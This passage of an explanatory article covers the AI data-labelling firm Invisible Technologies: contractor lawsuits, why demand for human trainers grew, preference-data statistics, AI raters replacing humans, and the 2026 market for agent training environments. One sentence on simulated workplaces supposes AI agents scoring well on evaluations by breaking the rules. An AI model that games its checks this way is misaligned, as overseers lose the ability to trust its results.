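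Safety trainers earned more, but they had to read, and possibly look at, sexual and violent material. They wrote prompts meant to produce such content and then labelled the results, so the job combined adversarial testing with producing training data. Invisible Technologies offered them therapy, crisis support and regular check-ins. They could opt out of a task "with the possibility of paid alternatives", which suggests opting out could sometimes cost them pay.

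### Contractors or employees

The trainers were contractors. Pedraza said Invisible had 6,000 contractors across its whole business by 2025. He told Pioneers of AI that about 366,000 people had applied in the previous year and that he thought the company had hired around 1,000. With hundreds of applicants for each place, Invisible was under little pressure to offer contractors more.

The podcast's host, Rana el Kaliouby, asked him about low pay, poor conditions and the lack of job security. He had already said Invisible paid "very good wages", depending on how complex the work was. On job security, he replied that jobs with corporate benefits and a pension were disappearing anyway, and that a more flexible economy would still offer plenty of ways to make money. He also wanted regulators not to overburden "responsible employers" such as Invisible, and said the company had concentrated on hiring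 in states that are "pro gig work, pro contractor, pro employer".

That account is candid about the company's interests, but it doesn't address the complaint about conditions. If traditional jobs really are disappearing, that explains why people accept contract work, but it doesn't establish whether a particular company is lawfully treating them as contractors.

At least one trainer has sued Invisible over whether its trainers are independent contractors. Jordan Crowley, an "Advanced AI Data Trainer" from Merced County, California, started work in about May 2023 and sued in San Francisco on 17 November 2023, on behalf of an estimated 50 or more workers in the state. Domb & Rauchwerger's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that Invisible wrongly classed them as contractors and so avoided paying overtime, providing breaks and covering the cost of computers and internet access. It also alleges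 that Invisible's payments partner charged them a fee each time they collected their wages.

These are allegations, and much of the complaint is standard wording that would fit almost any hourly job. The contractor agreement and the payment fee are among the few details specific to Invisible. It is unclear whether the case has ended, or how. The complaint does show that Invisible used a trainer in California in 2023. Few people consider California pro-contractor, so the hiring policy Pedraza described either came later or had exceptions.

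California law presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut that, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a company must prove three things:

- It does not control how the worker does the job.
- The work is outside the usual course of its business.
- The worker has an independently established trade or occupation of the same kind.

Clarkson represents workers in similar cases and has an interest in their winning, but the test itself is in the state's labour code.

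Invisible's own marketing could count against it under this test. In the chatbot case study, Invisible said the client's researchers had "entire units of manual trainers to toggle at will". The job ad for general trainers required 40 hours a week and told people who wanted part-time work not to apply. Training AI models was clearly part of the company's usual business by then. Invisible could respond that the ad also promised flexible hours, and that sales copy may not describe how it managed any particular worker.

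Crowley sued more than a year before the better-known case against Scale AI, in which a worker claimed to have been misclassified and underpaid. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) adds that the workers allegedly had too little time to draft answers to questions about self-harm and violence. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) covers a May 2025 suit against Surge AI, another supplier. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports a similar claim against a hiring start-up over more than 30,000 workers, about five times the number of contractors Pedraza counted at Invisible. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle its case, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post on a law firm's blog.

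## Why demand grew after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, other companies wanted chatbots of their own, and training each one took more human judgements than earlier models had needed. False answers became a bigger commercial problem once businesses were paying for the models. As the models improved, developers also needed better-qualified people to find their mistakes. All four causes probably helped Invisible grow, but no published figures show how much each contributed.

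### Rivals needed the same data

Much of the data-labelling industry used to work on self-driving cars. According to *Feeding the machine*, a press feature, workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones until ChatGPT's launch shifted the industry towards rating chatbot answers. OpenAI's rivals knew what data to buy because it had published the InstructGPT method. Raschka's *LLM Training* describes the same three training steps for ChatGPT and for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023.

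ChatGPT was also good advertising for Invisible, which had helped train it. In 2025, Bloomberg still described the work for OpenAI as Invisible's "claim to fame".

Forbes reports that contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, followed the one with OpenAI, but gives no dates. Invisible's own lists add Google, in its undated profile on the job site Built In Dublin, and Apple, in the AFCEA NOVA text. Asplund reports multi-year contracts with Microsoft, Cohere, AI21, Mistral and Perplexity.

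| Developer | Earliest source | Confirmed by the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Reuters, September 2024 | Yes |
| AI21 | Reuters, September 2024 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Reuters, September 2024 | No |
| Amazon | Invisible, January 2025 | Not known |
| Apple | AFCEA NOVA text, 2025 | Not known |
| Mistral, Perplexity | Asplund, undated | Not known |
| Google | Built In Dublin, undated | Not known |

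Each contract had begun by the date given, but could have begun earlier. Cohere, for example, could have hired Invisible at any time between spring 2022 and September 2024. Customers could have signed after OpenAI but before ChatGPT came out, so the order of the contracts alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT brought them in.

Cohere's use of Invisible is the best documented. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told Reuters that he had personally used Invisible's trainers to work out how to teach a model to find relevant information in a large set of data. It is less clear what Microsoft and Amazon bought. In September 2025 Fitzpatrick listed both as users of Invisible's software platform, alongside an insurer and a basketball team, so they may have bought other services as well as model training.

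In January 2025, Invisible Technologies (2025) said that 80% of leading AI model providers trusted it. It later claimed the same percentage for the models themselves.

### More comparisons for each model

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons, and it presents them alongside earlier public datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns | Average tokens per example |
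|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 798.5 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 3.0 | 251.5 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 3.0 | 152.5 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371.1 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237.2 |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 440.2 |

Meta collected 8.5 times as many comparisons as the two Anthropic datasets combined. That ratio doesn't measure how much more work Meta bought, because comparisons vary widely in the effort they take. The StackExchange comparisons, for example, come from users' votes on a question-and-answer site, so nobody had to pay a contractor for them. Meta's examples were also much longer than Anthropic's. Multiplying comparisons by average length gives about 30 times as much text, but that overstates how much there was to read, because later turns in a conversation repeat the earlier ones.

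The datasets also differ in which comparisons they keep. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic dropped ties and the weakest preferences. Meta's contractors had to choose an answer even if they were unsure, and say whether it was significantly, slightly or negligibly better. The near-ties were much less informative. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the human choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible, which is close to guessing.

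InstructGPT is harder still to compare. Its contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each of 33,207 prompts:

- With four answers each, that makes 33,207 × 6 = 199,242 pairs.
- With nine answers each, it makes 33,207 × 36 = 1,195,452 pairs.

Meta's total is therefore between 1.2 and 7 times InstructGPT's. But Meta's contractors compared only two answers to each prompt they wrote, because the researchers wanted as many different prompts as possible. If every comparison had its own prompt, Meta's dataset had about 43 times as many prompts as InstructGPT's. The amount of human work clearly rose, but no single multiple describes the increase.

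Meta also got more information from each choice. It changed the reward model's loss to include a margin, m, which was larger when the contractor had a stronger preference:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m )

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the ordinary loss is 0.13. Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

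The method's most valuable feature for a supplier was that its data went out of date. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. As the model improved, its answers changed, and a reward model trained only on the old answers became less accurate. Meta therefore needed new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this need for "on-policy" data as one of the two main challenges with preference data, along with the cost and difficulty of collecting it. Meta also had a reason to keep buying because it found that its reward models were still improving as it added data.

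Interconnects' *Llama 2*, an analysis of the release, estimates that the preference data cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 a comparison. At the $30 to $45 an hour that Asplund says Invisible charged, $18 would buy 24 to 36 minutes of work. That seems long for writing a prompt and choosing between two answers, even in a long conversation, so Meta may have paid less. Meta reported 10 million samples for Llama 3, but that figure includes demonstrations as well as preferences.

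Demand for demonstrations did not grow in the same way. Meta stopped collecting them for Llama 2 after 27,540, because a smaller set of good examples worked better than millions of mediocre ones from outside datasets. When its researchers checked 180 examples, they found that the model's answers were often as good as those written by people, so they moved more of the effort to comparisons. They also found that the choice of supplier could markedly affect the finished model. That would have helped a company that offered high-quality work, as Invisible said it did, though nothing suggests that Invisible worked on Llama 2.

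Pedraza said on Pioneers of AI that volume also rose because developers had used up all the public data on the internet and still needed more. Paid trainers could not have filled that gap. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of text before any human feedback, and its 1.4 million human comparisons of model answers contain at most about a thousandth as much. Trainers could, however, supply judgements of the model's own answers, which the internet did not contain.

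### False answers became expensive

Demand for human trainers grew after ChatGPT because mistakes became a greater business risk for AI companies. OpenAI had wanted to reduce hallucinations even before then, according to Pedraza. In 2023, a Google promotional video showed the company's chatbot wrongly identifying the satellite that first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Reuters reported the next year that AI companies knew such errors could put off business customers and were using human trainers, among other methods, to reduce them. A person familiar with OpenAI's process said its "Human Data Team" had dozens of experiments running at any time, some about hallucinations and others about writing style, with trainers from Invisible and other suppliers.

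Pedraza told Reuters that training was the second-largest cost for his AI customers, after computing. He gave no amounts and had an interest in presenting training as essential. Hallucinations are a plausible cause of the growth, particularly for Cohere, which sells to businesses, but nobody has published what any developer spent on reducing them.

A rater who knows too little to spot a confident falsehood can also make the problem worse, because the reward model learns to score confidence above accuracy. To avoid a similar knowledge gap between the reward model and the chat model, Meta's researchers built each reward model from a version of the chat model, so that both would have the same knowledge. Developers can't do this with human raters, so they have to hire people who already know the subject.

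### From undergraduates to physicians

Zhang told Reuters that in 2023 Cohere "could get away with hiring undergraduates" as its own trainers. By September 2024, when he spoke, it was using licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants. Fortune (2024) had reported the same change a month earlier. Companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists directly to label data, or paying suppliers such as Scale AI to find them. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI development platform Lightning AI, called this a "crazy use of legal hours", but thought it necessary for high-stakes uses such as legal advice.

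Pay reflected the change, though less at Invisible than at its competitors Outlier and Labelbox. Invisible paid up to $40 an hour, according to Reuters, while Outlier paid up to $50. Labelbox paid from $15 for basic topics to $200 for subjects such as quantum physics.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, gave developers another reason to want experts. A trainer may have to find the step where a long calculation went wrong, which is harder than choosing the better of two poems. In January 2025 The Information published a column headlined "A Competitor of Scale AI Doubles Its Revenue, Thanks to Reasoning". The headline doesn't name the competitor, but Invisible announced that same week that its revenue had more than doubled. Asplund also attributes the growth in demand for expert data to reasoning.

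Reasoning models probably explain only part of Invisible's growth in 2024. OpenAI released its first, o1, as a preview in September of that year. Developers would have been buying data for such models earlier, but they still needed ordinary comparisons for chatbots. The explanation fits some competitors better. In *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, Asplund credits reasoning models with the rapid growth of Handshake, Mercor and Prolific. Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by February 2025.

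### The cuts of March 2023

Invisible had dropped 31 of its OpenAI trainers by 16 March 2023, even though ChatGPT was spreading quickly, so demand did not simply rise with ChatGPT's popularity. A shortage of money was probably not the reason for the cuts, since Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI two months earlier.

In the staff meeting recording that Business Insider obtained, Palizban said that OpenAI's business needs had changed and that many of the contractors had been on projthat did not give OpenAI a high enough return. He also said OpenAI was "on the cusp of getting a lot more clarity" about its direction. In other words, OpenAI had been trying different kinds of data and was dropping the ones that did not help enough.

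The cut was a small, brief setback in a growing business. Invisible had hundreds of trainers on OpenAI's work, so 31 was at most about 15% of them, and by September 2024 Pedraza counted more than 1,000. But the cut shows that a developer could spend more on AI overall and still end a particular project at short notice.

Something similar happened on a larger scale at Mercor in 2025. According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a summary of a Business Insider report, Mercor ended a project for Meta that employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. It offered the workers similar work at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Mercor disputed some of the reported details but didn't specify which, and said its work was temporary by nature. Invisible is not known to have been involved in the project.

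### Replacing the rater

Developers have two main ways to train a model with fewer human ratings. One is to have another AI model judge the answers. Meta tested this in 2023 by asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's contractors on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons, while Meta's own reward model, trained on such comparisons, agreed with them on 63.2%. GPT-4 did better than the two publicly available reward models Meta tried, though it had not been trained for the task.

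Later models were much better judges. Asplund writes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, matched human raters on 85% of tasks, at 5% of the cost and 20 times the speed. He doesn't specify the tasks or what counted as a match. If the figures held for all of a developer's ratings, it could give 85% of them to a model and keep people for the rest:

new cost = 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.19 of the old cost

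The human share of ratings would fall to 15%. At the same prices, the total number of ratings would have to grow nearly sevenfold for a supplier to earn what it had before. Sacra therefore lists AI feedback as a risk to Invisible's business.

The other method uses rewards that a computer can check. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a model's code against a set of tests. No person has to rate anything, and the model can attempt the same problem thousands of times. *The Data Factory*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Labelbox's chief executive, Manu Sharma, describes how this has shifted human work from rating answers to building the environments in which models practise. Sharma calls these environments "gyms". Labelbox has an interest in selling such work, but the reasoning is sound because an expert can write a task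 and its test once, and a developer can reuse them many times.

Pedraza thinks a model will always need people to check and train it. Without their feedback, he told Pioneers of AI, "it's just talking to itself". That fairly describes a model that grades its own essays by its own standards. If the model has learned something false, it may make the mistake when it writes and miss it when it grades. Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two don't share errors.

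However, Pedraza's claim is wrong for work that can be tested independently. When a program fails to run, the model gets outside feedback without anyone reading the code. People still have to decide what the program should do and whether the tests measure that, but this can take far fewer hours than rating every attempt. Pedraza's argument is a reason for developers to keep some human judgement, but it is little help in estimating how much they need to buy.

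### The market in 2025 and 2026

Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale AI in June 2025. The deal gave Meta's rivals a reason to look for other suppliers, and eeNews Europe describes the resulting uncertainty in its report on Invisible's fundraising three months later. This was an opportunity for Invisible, though no developer is known to have moved its work there from Scale because of the deal. By the end of the year, 20VC's *Matt Fitzpatrick* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview, put Invisible's annual recurring revenue at $200 million, so its business was evidently still growing. The interview also covered whether data-labelling companies' revenue is real revenue or only the gross value of the work passing through them, most of which may be paid to the workers.

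Expert pay rose further at some of Invisible's competitors. In November 2026, Malone found platforms offering $100 an hour or more, including Mercor, a $10 billion company that had just raised another $250 million. Experts on these platforms review AI-generated work and demonstrate how they would approach a problem. The highest known rate at Invisible is still the $40 an hour that Reuters reported in 2024.

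Another competitor, micro1, has started paying businesses for the records they produce in their ordinary work. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it plans to spend $1 billion in a year on material such as operating procedures, project histories and records of how teams make decisions. It pays more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. Companies keep ownership of the records, and micro1 uses versions with identifying details removed to build practice environments for AI agents. Invisible Technologies' 2026 sales page, *We train the world's leading AI models*, also advertises "data partnerships", but does not disclose what data the company buys or how much it spends.

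Simulated workplaces have attracted smaller investments. Stanciuc reports that Plato raised $16 million. The company pays professionals to rebuild their jobs as simulations, from accounting to customer support. It checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, so that the agent can't score well by breaking the rules. Patronus AI raised $50 million in June 2026 to test agents in similar settings.

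Invisible offers services in this part of the market. Its sales page lists reinforcement learning environments first among eight services and RLHF last. Experts design the rubrics and automatic checks that grade the model's attempts. Another page describes training agents on complex tasks broken into "discrete, manageable steps", which is similar to how the company handled DoorDash's menus. Its experience of documenting office routines may therefore be more useful for training agents than it was for rating chatbot answers. However, these pages don't show whether developers are buying much of this service from Invisible.

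It is also unclear how long the boom will last. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes "a mix of confusion and awe" at the rise of companies that hire experts and build imitation versions of Salesforce and Excel, and warns that their best days might soon be over. Developers can also do more of the work themselves. Asplund reports that every frontier developer has built its own pool of annotators or bought a stake in a supplier, although they still use outside companies to check their data.
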